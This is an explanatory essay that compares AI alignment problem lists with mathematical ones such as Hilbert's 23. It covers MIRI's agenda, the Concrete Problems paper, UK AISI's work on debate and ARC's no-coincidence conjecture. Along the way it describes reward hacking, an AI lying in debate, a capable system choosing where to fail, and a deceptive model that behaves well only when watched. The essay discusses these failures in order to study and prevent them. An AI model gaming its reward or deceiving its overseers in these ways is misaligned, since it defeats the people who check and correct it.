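# How AI alignment problem lists differ from mathematical problem lists

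## Problem lists in mathematics and in AI alignment

A problem list is a published set of open problems that its author hopes other people will work on. Mathematicians have used such lists to direct research for more than a century, and the best known is the one David Hilbert presented in Paris in 1900. Researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, have written their own lists since the early 2010s.

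Some alignment researchers admire what Hilbert's list of problems did for mathematics and want their own field to have similar shared targets and an agreed way of telling when someone has reached one. Others think the analogy is misleading because a mathematical problem has an exact statement, a solution that experts can check and no deadline, while alignment problems change along with AI systems, lack an agreed test of success and may need to be solved by a certain time.

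### Hilbert's problems

Hilbert spoke at the Sorbonne on the morning of 8 August 1900, at the second International Congress of Mathematicians. The occasion was smaller than its later fame suggests. The organisers had expected a thousand people and about 250 came, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026). Hilbert also did not have a plenary slot. The historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness, in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (2000), places the talk in the section on bibliography and history, where Hilbert had time to describe only ten of his problems. The Göttingen Academy of Sciences published all 23 soon afterwards. Two people commented after the talk, one of whom, the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, said that colleagues of his had already more or less solved the second problem.

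Hilbert's list became famous over the following decades. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's, spoke of an "honors class" of mathematicians who had solved one of the 23 problems. It is hard to tell how much of this fame was due to the list itself, and the same problems from an unknown author might have been ignored. Hilbert was already among the most respected mathematicians alive, and Göttingen had the world's leading mathematics department. Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics interviewed by the Simons Foundation, gives both Hilbert and Göttingen some of the credit.

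Hilbert's printed address, *Mathematical Problems* (1900), begins with several pages on what makes a problem good. He first cautioned that it is difficult, and often impossible, to judge a problem's value beforehand, because the value depends on what science gains from it. One of his examples was Fermat's last theorem, the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert thought the problem very special and apparently unimportant, but it led Ernst Kummer to introduce ideal numbers, and by 1900 the theory that grew out of them was central to number theory. On this view, much of a problem's value comes from the methods people invent while working on it, even if they never solve it.

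Hilbert still thought there were general criteria for a good problem, and one was clarity. He quoted an old French mathematician who said a theory was complete only when you could explain it to the first man you met in the street. Hilbert demanded this clarity even more of a problem. He also thought a problem should be hard enough to tempt people, but not wholly out of reach, "lest it mock at our efforts".

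His condition on solutions is stricter. It must be possible to prove a solution correct in a finite number of steps from a finite number of hypotheses, which must be stated exactly as part of the problem. Because the assumptions are fixed in advance and each step follows logically from earlier ones, a reader who distrusts the author can check the solution and reach the same verdict.

Hilbert applied this standard beyond arithmetic. He expected geometry, mechanics and physics to keep supplying problems, and he wanted mathematicians to give the concepts from these fields axioms as exact as those of arithmetic. Alignment researchers who hope for exactly stated problems need to do the same for terms such as "goal" and "intend".

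A proof that something cannot be done also counts as a solution. For about two thousand years, geometers tried to construct a square with exactly the area of a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann completed the proof that no such construction exists. Hilbert listed squaring the circle among the old problems that had been solved in a fully satisfactory way, "although in another sense than that originally intended". He was also convinced, though he admitted nobody had proved it, that every definite mathematical problem can be settled exactly, either by an answer or by a proof that no answer is possible.

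The logician Kurt Gödel weakened that conviction in 1931. He proved that any consistent system of axioms of the usual kind, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Hilbert's first problem concerns one such statement for the usual axioms of set theory. This is the continuum hypothesis, the conjecture that no infinity lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the real numbers. Gödel and later Paul Cohen together showed that the axioms do not decide it. Some mathematicians think this result settles the problem. Others are still looking for better axioms, and the programme of the 2026 congress included a lecture on that search.

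Hilbert also broke his own rules, since some of his 23 problems are research programmes more than questions. Later lists followed those rules more closely. In 1998 the American mathematician Stephen Smale published eighteen problems for the coming century, in reply to an invitation partly inspired by Hilbert's example. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute announced seven Millennium Problems, with a million-dollar prize for each, and worded them precisely enough to leave little room for dispute about what would win the prize.

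### What alignment means, and an early comparison

In *Math for AI Safety* (2026), the mathematician Lionel Levine gives an everyday example of misalignment. A company builds a system that recommends content and intends it to benefit users. Nobody defines "benefit", so the company measures success by the time users spend on the platform, which it can count. Content that leaves people angry, anxious or misinformed can score well because it holds their attention. The system works as designed, but time on the platform is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the benefit the company wanted.

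The example also shows why authors disagree about whose intentions count. If the company is happy with the extra hours, the recommender serves its owner but fails its users, so whether it is aligned depends on whose intentions one means. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, writes of systems that "reliably act as we intend them to", without saying who "we" are. Levine treats what AI ought to do, and who decides, as questions for philosophy, ethics, economics and politics, and assigns mathematics only part of the work.

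The lists also differ in scale. A single entry on Hilbert's list is one question, or at most a few. The pseudonymous writer alkjash, in an essay on AI safety for mathematicians, warns against treating AI safety as a single problem like the Riemann hypothesis (a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and part of Hilbert's eighth problem). AI safety covers many connected problems, so the fair comparison is between individual items on each list.

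Alignment writers were comparing their open problems with those of mathematics by 2011, when Luke Muehlhauser published a blog post called *Open Problems*. Muehlhauser later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. He began with three unsolved physics problems that Einstein had read about in a book by Henri Poincaré before his 1905 papers, then turned to Hilbert's 23 problems and the Clay Institute's seven. He complained that even people able to work on "Friendly AI", his circle's name for safe and well-intentioned AI, often had no clear picture of the field's open problems. He wanted someone to define each problem with some precision, discuss how it interacts with the others, point readers to existing work and suggest where to go next.

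The interactions are the unfamiliar part of that programme. Hilbert grouped related problems together, but a mathematician can mostly work on one and ignore the rest. His third problem, on the volumes of tetrahedra, does not depend on progress on prime numbers, for example. In a reply under the post, Muehlhauser explained that solving some alignment problems would make others unnecessary to solve, and that nobody knew which scenarios would come about or which problems would be solved first. Which problems need solving therefore depends on how events unfold, and some of the work will turn out to be redundant.

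One commenter asked whether it was wise to publish Muehlhauser's questions if the answers would let someone build a Friendly AI, a worry that would hardly occur to a reader of Hilbert's problems. The commenter argued that the Manhattan Project would never have published a list of questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb. Muehlhauser replied that he planned to publish problem definitions that reduce existential risk and hoped not to publish any that increase it. When pressed, he said he had no more substantive answer yet.

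### The alignment lists

The lists that followed took very different forms. MIRI released its technical agenda in December 2014 and announced it on its website in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, lists subjects for research. Four concern the design of highly reliable agents: realistic world-models; decision theory; logical uncertainty, or how to assign something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved; and Vingean reflection, or reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Two broader headings follow, one on designs that tolerate their makers' errors and one on how a system could learn human values. MIRI later changed the title to *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations"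 became the name for this style of research, which seeks mathematical theories of reasoning and goal-directed agents as a basis for alignment.

A group from Google Brain, OpenAI and two universities chose problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design, and illustrated five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot:

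- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot scores well on its stated objective while defeating the purpose, for instance by switching off its own vision so that it finds no mess.
- **Scalable oversight:** the robot has to treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, though people can only occasionally check what it throws away.
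- **Safe exploration:** the robot tries out mopping strategies, and one of them puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- **Distributional shift:** the robot takes habits from an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous.

The first of the five problems is far from meeting Hilbert's requirement that a problem's statement contain exact hypotheses, and finding the right hypotheses is a large part of the work. If the designers penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, they have to define "change". They might measure the difference between the room's present state and its state at the start, but then the robot will resist every change, including those that other people make. They might instead compare the room with how it would have been had the robot stood still, but that fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly stopping is not passive. Both measures also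 depend on how the designers describe the room. For example, a spinning fan is constant under one description and always changing under another. Amodei and colleagues offered these measures as preliminary ideas.

Later lists were wider in scope. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set out four broad problem areas in 2021, and in 2024 Usman Anwar and colleagues described eighteen challenges for large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots.

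In 2025 the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include the UK AI Security Institute, began paying for alignment work. Entries on the institute's problem list contain a summary of the problem, followed by questions on which the institute knows of no earlier work. Many of the questions are requests to produce something, such as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) that measures how well AI systems judge research advice. Whoever builds this benchmark must also show that scores do not simply rise as AI improves in general, presumably because a problem that disappears as models grow does not need alignment researchers.

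Unlike the Clay Institute, which pays a million dollars for a finished solution, the Alignment Project offers researchers up to £1 million to do the work. Its first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. A funder can pay for research in advance without having decided what would count as a solution.

Levine's list of September 2026 is the closest to Hilbert's in form. His paper has eight numbered problems for mathematicians with no background in AI safety, and an online repository holds many more. The eighth problem is based on a known failure in a video game, where an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, then kept running right when researchers moved the coin. Levine simplifies the game to one dimension and puts the coin in a random place in a small fraction ε of the training episodes. The problem is to find the probability that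 a small trained network moves right when the coin is elsewhere, as a function of ε, the size of the network and the way the input is encoded. A theorem gives the answer for linear policies, the simplest kind, but the problem is open for networks of finite size, even with two neurons and even when ε is zero.

AI systems wrote many of the candidate problems. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 produced about 200 pages of them overnight. Levine then had OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol check whether each problem was open, well posed (precise enough to have a definite answer) and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The repository started from the problems that passed. Hilbert would have recognised the first two tests, but the third has no real counterpart in his address, because he was content to judge a problem by the mathematics that came out of it.

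Four of the lists show the spread of forms.

| Year | List | Number and form of items | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein, for MIRI | Six research topics, four of them under one heading | None in the headings, which name subjects |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Five problems, posed as questions about a cleaning robot | Proposed experiments for each problem |
| 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Problem summaries, each with new questions | Set question by question, as with the benchmark that must not track general progress |
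| 2026 | Levine | Eight mathematical problems in the paper, more in the repository | A proof, a refutation or a computed answer; a companion site gives verdicts on submitted solutions with Lean, software that checks every step of a formal proof |

### Three contrasts

The usual case against the analogy rests on three contrasts, the first being that mathematical statements stay fixed. The continuum hypothesis is the same conjecture now as in 1900, whereas alignment problems concern machines that engineers keep replacing. Amodei and colleagues had the learning systems of 2016 in mind and noted that other kinds were possible. This contrast has exceptions, however. Levine's coin problem will mean the same thing in fifty years, and some of Hilbert's problems were loose enough for later mathematicians to read them in more than one way.

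The second difference is in how solutions are checked. In principle, a correct proof convinces anyone with the patience to follow it. There is no comparable check for the cleaning robot, which may go through a month of trials without breaking a vase and then break one in the next building. This difference is not absolute either, since experts have accepted proofs that later turned out to be wrong.

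The third contrast is time. Hilbert set no deadlines, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis will be worth as much to mathematicians in 2100 as it would be today. Alignment researchers may have a deadline after which a result would come too late to use, and they do not know when it is. As one measure of the pace of AI progress, Levine cites the length of software tasks that AI systems complete about half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently.

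## The case for stating alignment as mathematical problems

Some researchers want alignment problems written as statements that someone can prove or refute, a form mathematicians and computer scientists would recognise. One practical reason is that a complexity theorist who has never trained a language model can still work on a question about algorithms, as long as the question is complete as written. In May 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) thought there were already enough well-defined problems to occupy ten times as many alignment theorists.

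Exact statements also make it easier to discover that a belief is wrong. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, bases its work on the belief that all surprising mathematical structure has an explanation, including the structure inside a neural network. Some researchers ARC talked to agreed and others did not, and neither side could do much to persuade the other while the claim was informal. In 2025, ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* replaced it with a precise conjecture. ARC wrote that it would like to know if the conjecture is false, because it might then lose faith in its approach and move to another.

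The most ambitious hope is for guarantees that outlast any one generation of AI systems. Engineers can test this year's model thoroughly and still learn little about next year's. A theorem about every model that a certain training method produces would still apply when a company uses that method to train a larger model. It would apply only while its assumptions hold, and a new kind of system may violate them.

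### MIRI's idealised agents

In MIRI's 2014 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein were concerned with future systems more intelligent than people. Nobody knew how engineers would design or build such systems, so experiments on the software of 2014 might not have produced anything useful. They chose instead to develop "basic conceptual tools and theory" that would help with a wide range of designs, and this meant studying idealised agents. An idealised agent is a mathematical description of something that has beliefs and goals and chooses actions, usually without limits on memory or running time.

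They published six supporting papers, one for each topic on the agenda, and said that many of the open problems were tractable enough for newcomers. The first topic, realistic world-models, shows what was missing from existing theory. Textbook models usually treat the agent as separate from the world it acts on, but a real machine is part of that world, and its actions can change its own hardware and code.

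Mathematicians can learn about agents without knowing how anyone will build them. One result from this style of research concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate with it and otherwise defects.

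When two copies of this program meet, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. Löb showed that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the two programs cooperate in a game where the standard theory predicts that they defect.

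The result holds on any hardware, but only for programs that are very different from large neural networks. Their code must be simple enough to reason about exactly, and in the basic version they can search for proofs without a time limit.

Soares and Fallenstein also looked for topics that were "tractable, uncrowded, and focused", and for research that people could not delegate, presumably to AI systems. In the discussion of *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted this order of work, arguing that safety theory and capable machines would have to develop together and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. The objection has become stronger since, because researchers now have far more than primitive prototypes. They understand little of what happens inside a large language model, but they know a good deal about how companies train one.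 MIRI researchers later made notable progress on logical uncertainty with a method called logical induction, but MIRI itself became much less hopeful about the agenda.

### Turning a safety argument into problems

UK AISI starts from proposed methods for making AI systems safe. For each method, the team sketches a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch has gaps, and the team tries to restate each one as a well-defined problem in an existing field, such as complexity theory or game theory. It then looks for specialists in that field who do not yet work on alignment and offers them funding.

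The UK AISI team takes this approach because the usefulness of any piece of research depends on what everyone else is doing. Without a map of how the problems fit together, researchers tend to choose ones that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter more. In 2011, Muehlhauser worried about how alignment problems depend on one another. The team addresses this by working out the dependencies first, so that a specialist can take one subproblem and ignore the rest.

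The team began with honesty. A deceptive system could hide the very information people need to judge whether it is safe, and honesty is easier to define precisely than most other things people want from AI. The method the team examined is debate, in which developers train AI systems on a game whose winning strategy should be to give honest and accurate answers, with people judging some of the claims. A developer who relied on debate would have to defend four claims:

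- Training has taught the systems to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly after release.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

Debate may not always reward correct answers. In some debates, a dishonest debater can quickly construct an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially long to find the flaw, which can make lying much easier than telling the truth. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The team wants a version of debate in which this cannot happen, and can state that requirement in terms of complexity theory.

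The last claim implicitly assumes that errors occur at random. Learning theory can typically guarantee that a system will answer correctly in all but a small fraction ε of cases, but a sufficiently capable system could choose where to fail. If it answered a million routine questions honestly and lied about one dangerous plan, it could cause enormous harm despite a tiny average error.

Human judges may also be wrong in predictable ways on some topics. "People are biased" is too vague for a theorem, so the team assumes that judges answer an unknown fraction ε of the questions incorrectly. It then asks for a form of debate that can detect when wrong answers to some fraction ε of the questions would change the final answer, and that reports uncertainty in those cases. This still assumes a lot about people, as the team admits, but it is a weaker assumption than that their errors are unbiased,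 and it gives theorists a definite problem to work on.

The team hopes to use such results to build what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will produce a system with some specified property if it has enough resources, such as training time, good human data and network capacity. The team thinks that tests on current models may be too weak to establish safety and that full formal verification may be too hard, so asymptotic guarantees are a compromise. The proofs leave open whether real training ever gets close enough to the ideal, so the team also wants experiments and further theory on that question.

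The team wrote that many of the problems on its list were "not concrete enough to work on yet", and some of the theoretical ones need a definition before anyone can prove anything. For example, debate rewards correctness, but the team would prefer to aim for honesty, which it thinks is a weaker condition. One of its open problems is to define honesty formally.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

One item on UK AISI's list does have an exact statement, which comes from ARC. It builds on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians are confident of some statements that nobody has proved. Most believe, for example, that every digit appears equally often in the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits instead of 10%, they would expect someone to find out why. Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has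 a reason, which could be an argument that makes the coincidence unsurprising without proving it.

ARC needed a setting in which "outrageous coincidence" and "reason" have exact meanings, so it chose reversible circuits. A circuit passes a string of bits (zeros and ones) through gates, each of which performs a small fixed operation on a few bits. In a reversible circuit, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the whole circuit can be run backwards.

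ARC's circuits map 3n bits to 3n bits, where n can be any whole number. ARC suggests stacking n² layers of gates as one way to make a random circuit. Each layer randomly divides the 3n bits into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group, chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

The coincidence is a property that ARC calls P. The circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

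A short count shows how unlikely this is. The last n bits of the input are fixed and the other 2n are free, so there are 2²ⁿ inputs to try. If the circuit scrambles its input like a random shuffle, each output has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of ending in n zeros. On average, then, 2²ⁿ/2ⁿ = 2ⁿ of the outputs will do so. The chance that none does is about

(1 − 1/2ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

With n = 10, there are 1,048,576 inputs to try, and about 1,024 of them should be hits. The chance of no hits is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. As n grows, this chance shrinks much faster than the number of possible circuits increases, so for large n, not even one circuit should have the property by chance. This estimate assumes that deep random circuits behave like random shuffles, which is a widely used conjecture.

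Some circuits do have the property, however. If an input ends in n zeros, a circuit that flips every bit turns them into n ones, so the output can't end in n zeros. The reason is easy to see in this case. ARC conjectures that every circuit with property P has some reason for having it, which someone could write down briefly enough for a computer to check.

The checking is the job of a verifier, an algorithm V that receives a circuit C together with a further string of bits called the advice string. The verifier has to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. The conjecture is that there is a verifier for which both of these hold:

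- For every circuit C with property P, some advice string makes V accept, and the length of the string is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string exists.

An advice string is a little like a proof and V is like a proof checker, except that V may accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. There are then only 2ⁿ different cases, each with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of a hit, so the chance of no hits is about 1/e, or 37%. Some circuits of this kind will have the property, and V must accept those. If V can accept them only because the untouched bits make the property plausible, it will also accept similar circuits that lack it.

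The 99% in the conjecture matters because, if V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this equation means that whenever a search through an enormous number of possibilities finds nothing, there is a short proof that nothing was there. ARC and most complexity theorists think the equation is false. With the 99% threshold, V only has to detect that a circuit has some structure that could lead to P, and most random circuits have none.

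ARC has limited evidence for the conjecture. It generated small circuits with property P and found an obvious structure responsible in each, but large circuits may be different. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, an ARC researcher said that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One commenter argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than "we checked it and it's true". ARC replied that it agrees about ordinary facts, but that its claim concerns only coincidences so extreme that you wouldn't expect even one to occur by chance.

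The conjecture would be an exact statement, as Hilbert required, but it might not have the solution he also required. ARC suspects that, if the conjecture is true, the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. ARC would still be happy to find a particular verifier that seems to work, even if no one could prove that it does.

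An outsider was soon able to build on the conjecture's exact wording without joining ARC or running experiments. Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist who had left an assistant professorship to do independent alignment research, asked about the 99% in the comments and had an idea for bringing it closer to 100%. In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, he proved that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself.

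### From circuits to neural networks

ARC is interested in circuits because it is interested in neural networks. A network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network makes few errors on its training data. A network with random weights would almost certainly do very badly. A trained network that predicts text well is therefore a kind of outrageous coincidence, and by Gowers's principle something about its weights should explain it. The explanation could be far too complicated for a person to read, but ARC only needs a computer to be able to use it.

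Such an explanation might help with harmful behaviour too rare to show up in tests. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's weights, without having seen an example. It plans to monitor the model during training, record structure as it appears, and use this as advice for an algorithm that makes the estimate. Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate.

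A proof of the circuit conjecture would not show that this plan works. Trained networks are not reversible circuits, and the conjecture is only that a good advice string exists, which does not help much if nobody can find it. ARC worries about finding it because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an observer with realistic computing power learns nothing from the code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled in a similar way, studying the finished network could be hopeless, so ARC wants to watch the network as it learns.

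ARC's current work has a more modest goal. *Competing with sampling* explains that ARC's researchers now try to beat random sampling, the usual method, which runs a network on many random inputs and averages the results. They believe that for any type of network and any desired precision, some "mechanistic" method estimates the network's behaviour at least as well as sampling does, on average over networks with random weights. They call this the matching sampling principle.

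A mechanistic method never assumes that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC illustrates this with the problem of estimating what proportion of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 do. A sampler would estimate 52% for the whole range. A mechanistic estimator starts with a heuristic argument that the proportion should be about half, and treats each number's result as unrelated to the others. The checks therefore change the estimate only for those 1,000 numbers, out of more than a billion, and the overall estimate stays very close to 50%. If that turned out to be badly wrong, ARC would expect to find a reason, which it could add to the estimator as advice.

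The caution makes sense for a model that might behave well only when someone is watching. Someone who samples a million good answers will expect more of them, and a deceptive model could exploit that expectation.

ARC reported progress in May 2026 in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, which describes an algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The algorithm approximates the distribution of values in each layer and uses the result to approximate the next layer's distribution, without running the network on any particular input. It clearly outperforms sampling for wide networks, and ARC also used it to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs. However, these networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC is trying to extend the method to trained networks, which any practical use would require.

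Few people are doing this work. ARC has eight employees, according to *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, Antena 3's Romanian account of a 2026 New York Times report. One of them, the physicist Mike Winer, puts the chance that ARC helps prevent a catastrophe at 1% and thinks this is reason enough to try. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* presents lectures by ARC's leader, Christiano (2026). The host, Rob Wiblin, introduces them by describing ARC's research as a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely.

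### Mathematicians arrive

For most of the period since 2014, few established mathematicians worked on alignment. An early sign of change came at the end of 2025, when the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute held a six-week programme called *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*. Its organisers believed that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but did not know where to begin.

The best-known recruit is Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026. He first announced that he would join OpenAI. In September he instead founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley (Jackson, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*). The non-profit has an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving and is hiring dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields. It is seeking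 "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying the risks of AI (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

MAISI's first full research semester is due to begin in January 2027 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes plans for seminars and working groups like those of a university department. Unlike a department, MAISI will skip peer review when necessary and publish through lecture notes and blogs, because Tsimerman sees the work as a race. He says he would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened.

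Tsimerman's argument for involving mathematicians is a little different from UK AISI's. UK AISI wants to give specialists a finished question. Tsimerman says nobody yet has the right ideas for making a superintelligent system safe, and that mathematicians are used to working without them. One of his questions is how to find out what a neural network has learned from the "pile of numbers" inside it. In that form, it is closer to a research programme than to a conjecture. In an essay that November, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) argued for mathematics as a way to understand a technology's foundations rigorously and reproducibly.

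Levine's repository, released the same month as MAISI, offers mathematicians questions they can start on immediately. AI models drafted most of them, which suggests that well-posed questions are no longer scarce. It is harder to tell which answers would matter for a real AI system, and so far Levine's process has relied on an AI model for much of that judgment too.

### Whether the formalisation is the hard part

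Critics of the mathematical approach say that most of the difficulty lies in stating the problem. Once someone has found an exact question that captures what people mean by "honest" or "safe", answering it may be comparatively routine. If the question misses what they mean, a correct answer could be useless.

ARC's path to its conjecture gives the critics some support. Its researchers first tried a version about graphs (networks of points and lines) that contain far more triangles than chance would predict. They proved it, but the reason it was true was not very interesting, so they moved on to circuits. Their next candidate concerned circuits that take n bits and output a single bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. This candidate failed because many deep random circuits give the same output for every input, so the coincidence is common. A verifier could also do well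 without an explanation by trying the circuit on a few random inputs.

ARC then considered circuits with 2n bits of input and n bits of output that never output all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer helped, but random circuits of this kind still did not behave like random functions. Reversible circuits solved this second problem too, as far as ARC knows. If someone finds another trick that makes the conjecture easy, ARC says it will revise the wording, because it cares about the informal idea. Mathematicians, by contrast, would not have reworded Fermat's last theorem if it had turned out to have a one-page proof.

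Winer ran into the same difficulty when he used ChatGPT in his work at ARC. According to Antena 3, he asked it to write out one of his conjectures unambiguously and then to prove or refute it. He told it not to use tricks to get round the spirit of the problem. He would not have needed that instruction if the statement had fully captured his question.

Defenders of the approach accept that formalising is hard but think it is worth attempting. ARC's researchers could identify why each version they discarded had failed, and they learned from each failure what the next version needed. An informal principle could have contained the same flaws for years without anyone noticing. This is a good reply as long as somebody can recognise a bad formalisation. ARC's researchers could, because they had a clear enough idea of what an uninteresting solution would look like.

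UK AISI defends its approach by keeping the notions it formalises narrow. A commenter on its agenda agreed that one might formalise a vague notion much narrower than alignment as a whole, but argued that some notions expand to include the entire problem and are then "too hard to formalize first and apply second". One example was systematic human error, because every error is systematic in a detailed enough model of a person. The commenter argued that people would instead have to find safe ways for AI systems to learn such notions. The team replied that it assumes a fraction ε of judgments are wrong, which avoids modelling the person. That works for debate, where the designers only need to know whether a few wrong judgments could change the result, but it would not define a correct judgment on a question where people disagree.

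ARC has not solved this part of the problem either. Its plan requires a mathematical function that scores a model's behaviour as better or worse, and ARC acknowledges that people have long looked for exact rules of morality without success. A researcher there calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. In the version he finds most plausible, an AI system would help its user according to the user's present preferences and leave hard questions to the user's later judgment. Someone would then have to define exactly how improving the user's world differs from persuading the user that it has improved.

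## The case for listing problems that can be measured

Other researchers would start with a failure they can reproduce in a working AI system, without first defining the problem exactly. They would choose a way to score the failure and compare remedies by how much each improves the score. People who disagree about what honesty is can still run the same test on the same model and get roughly the same number. That gives them something like the shared verdict mathematicians get from a proof.

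A score is weaker evidence than a proof, though. It covers only the cases someone tested, and it is usually a proxy, so it can improve while the thing people care about gets worse. Measurable problems are still attractive because researchers can get answers within days about the kinds of trained models people use, which the theorems mostly do not cover yet.

### Experiments for a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wrote their 2016 list with this kind of research in mind. Much of the public discussion of AI accidents had been about superintelligent agents with badly chosen goals, and they thought focusing on such extreme scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation. They expected experiments on existing systems to help address long-term risks too.

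"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" groups its five problems by where a design goes wrong. Side effects and reward hacking both happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is needed when designers can judge the system's work correctly but lack the resources to do so often. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the objective is right, the first because the system is still learning and the second because it has learned from unrepresentative experience.

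*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* proposes experiments for each problem, most of them small. The one for side effects is a toy world in which an agent has to move a block past a lot of vases. The agent isn't told to avoid the vases, and the layout changes every time so that it can't memorise a safe route. If a method works there, researchers can try it in more realistic settings and eventually on new tasks.

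In the oversight experiment, an agent learns a simple control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but sees its reward in only a random 10% of attempts. The experimenter knows the reward for every attempt, so they can check whether the agent learns nearly as quickly as one that always sees its reward. The next step would be Atari games, where an agent might work out the scoring by asking about the reward at a few well-chosen moments.

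Research on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical, and Amodei and colleagues thought experiments that provoke the problem would clarify it. They started from an existing idea, the delusion box, which lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it seems to be earning a high reward. They wanted simulated worlds in which this opportunity arises naturally, for example because the agent can bend the light around it. An agent trained with a good learning method would still pursue the real goal.

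For safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed building a set of toy environments with very different traps, all of which a clever agent could predict, and finding a single design that avoids every trap. Its example for distributional shift was a speech recogniser trained on a standard dataset and then tested on noisy or accented recordings. The recogniser could pass even if it transcribed those recordings badly, as long as its confidence matched its accuracy. Systems at the time were usually overconfident when they got such speech wrong.

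*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did not settle what counts as a harmful "change", but a test designer can avoid the general question by building a world where the answer is obvious. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) did this with a puzzle based on Sokoban, a video game in which the player pushes boxes around. The agent earns reward only for reaching a goal, but a separate performance function, used to grade it, also subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where it can't be moved out again. However, an agent could score perfectly by learning only about boxes and corners, without learning to avoid other harmful changes such as breaking a vase.

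### Choosing the problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised and extended the 2016 list, and two people worked on both. By 2021, large models had begun to show abilities that their makers had not planned. GPT-3, for example, learned arithmetic as it grew larger, although nobody had explicitly taught it. Finding hazardous abilities before release therefore became a separate research problem.

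Their list has twelve problems in four areas. Robustness means withstanding rare events and deliberate attacks, and monitoring means detecting misuse, unreliable answers and hidden functions. Alignment, in the narrower sense they use, means giving systems objectives that reflect human values and do not fail when a system pursues them hard. The fourth area, systemic safety, has no equivalent in the cleaning robot example. It covers a system's surroundings, such as the security of the software it runs on and the judgment of the institutions in charge of it.

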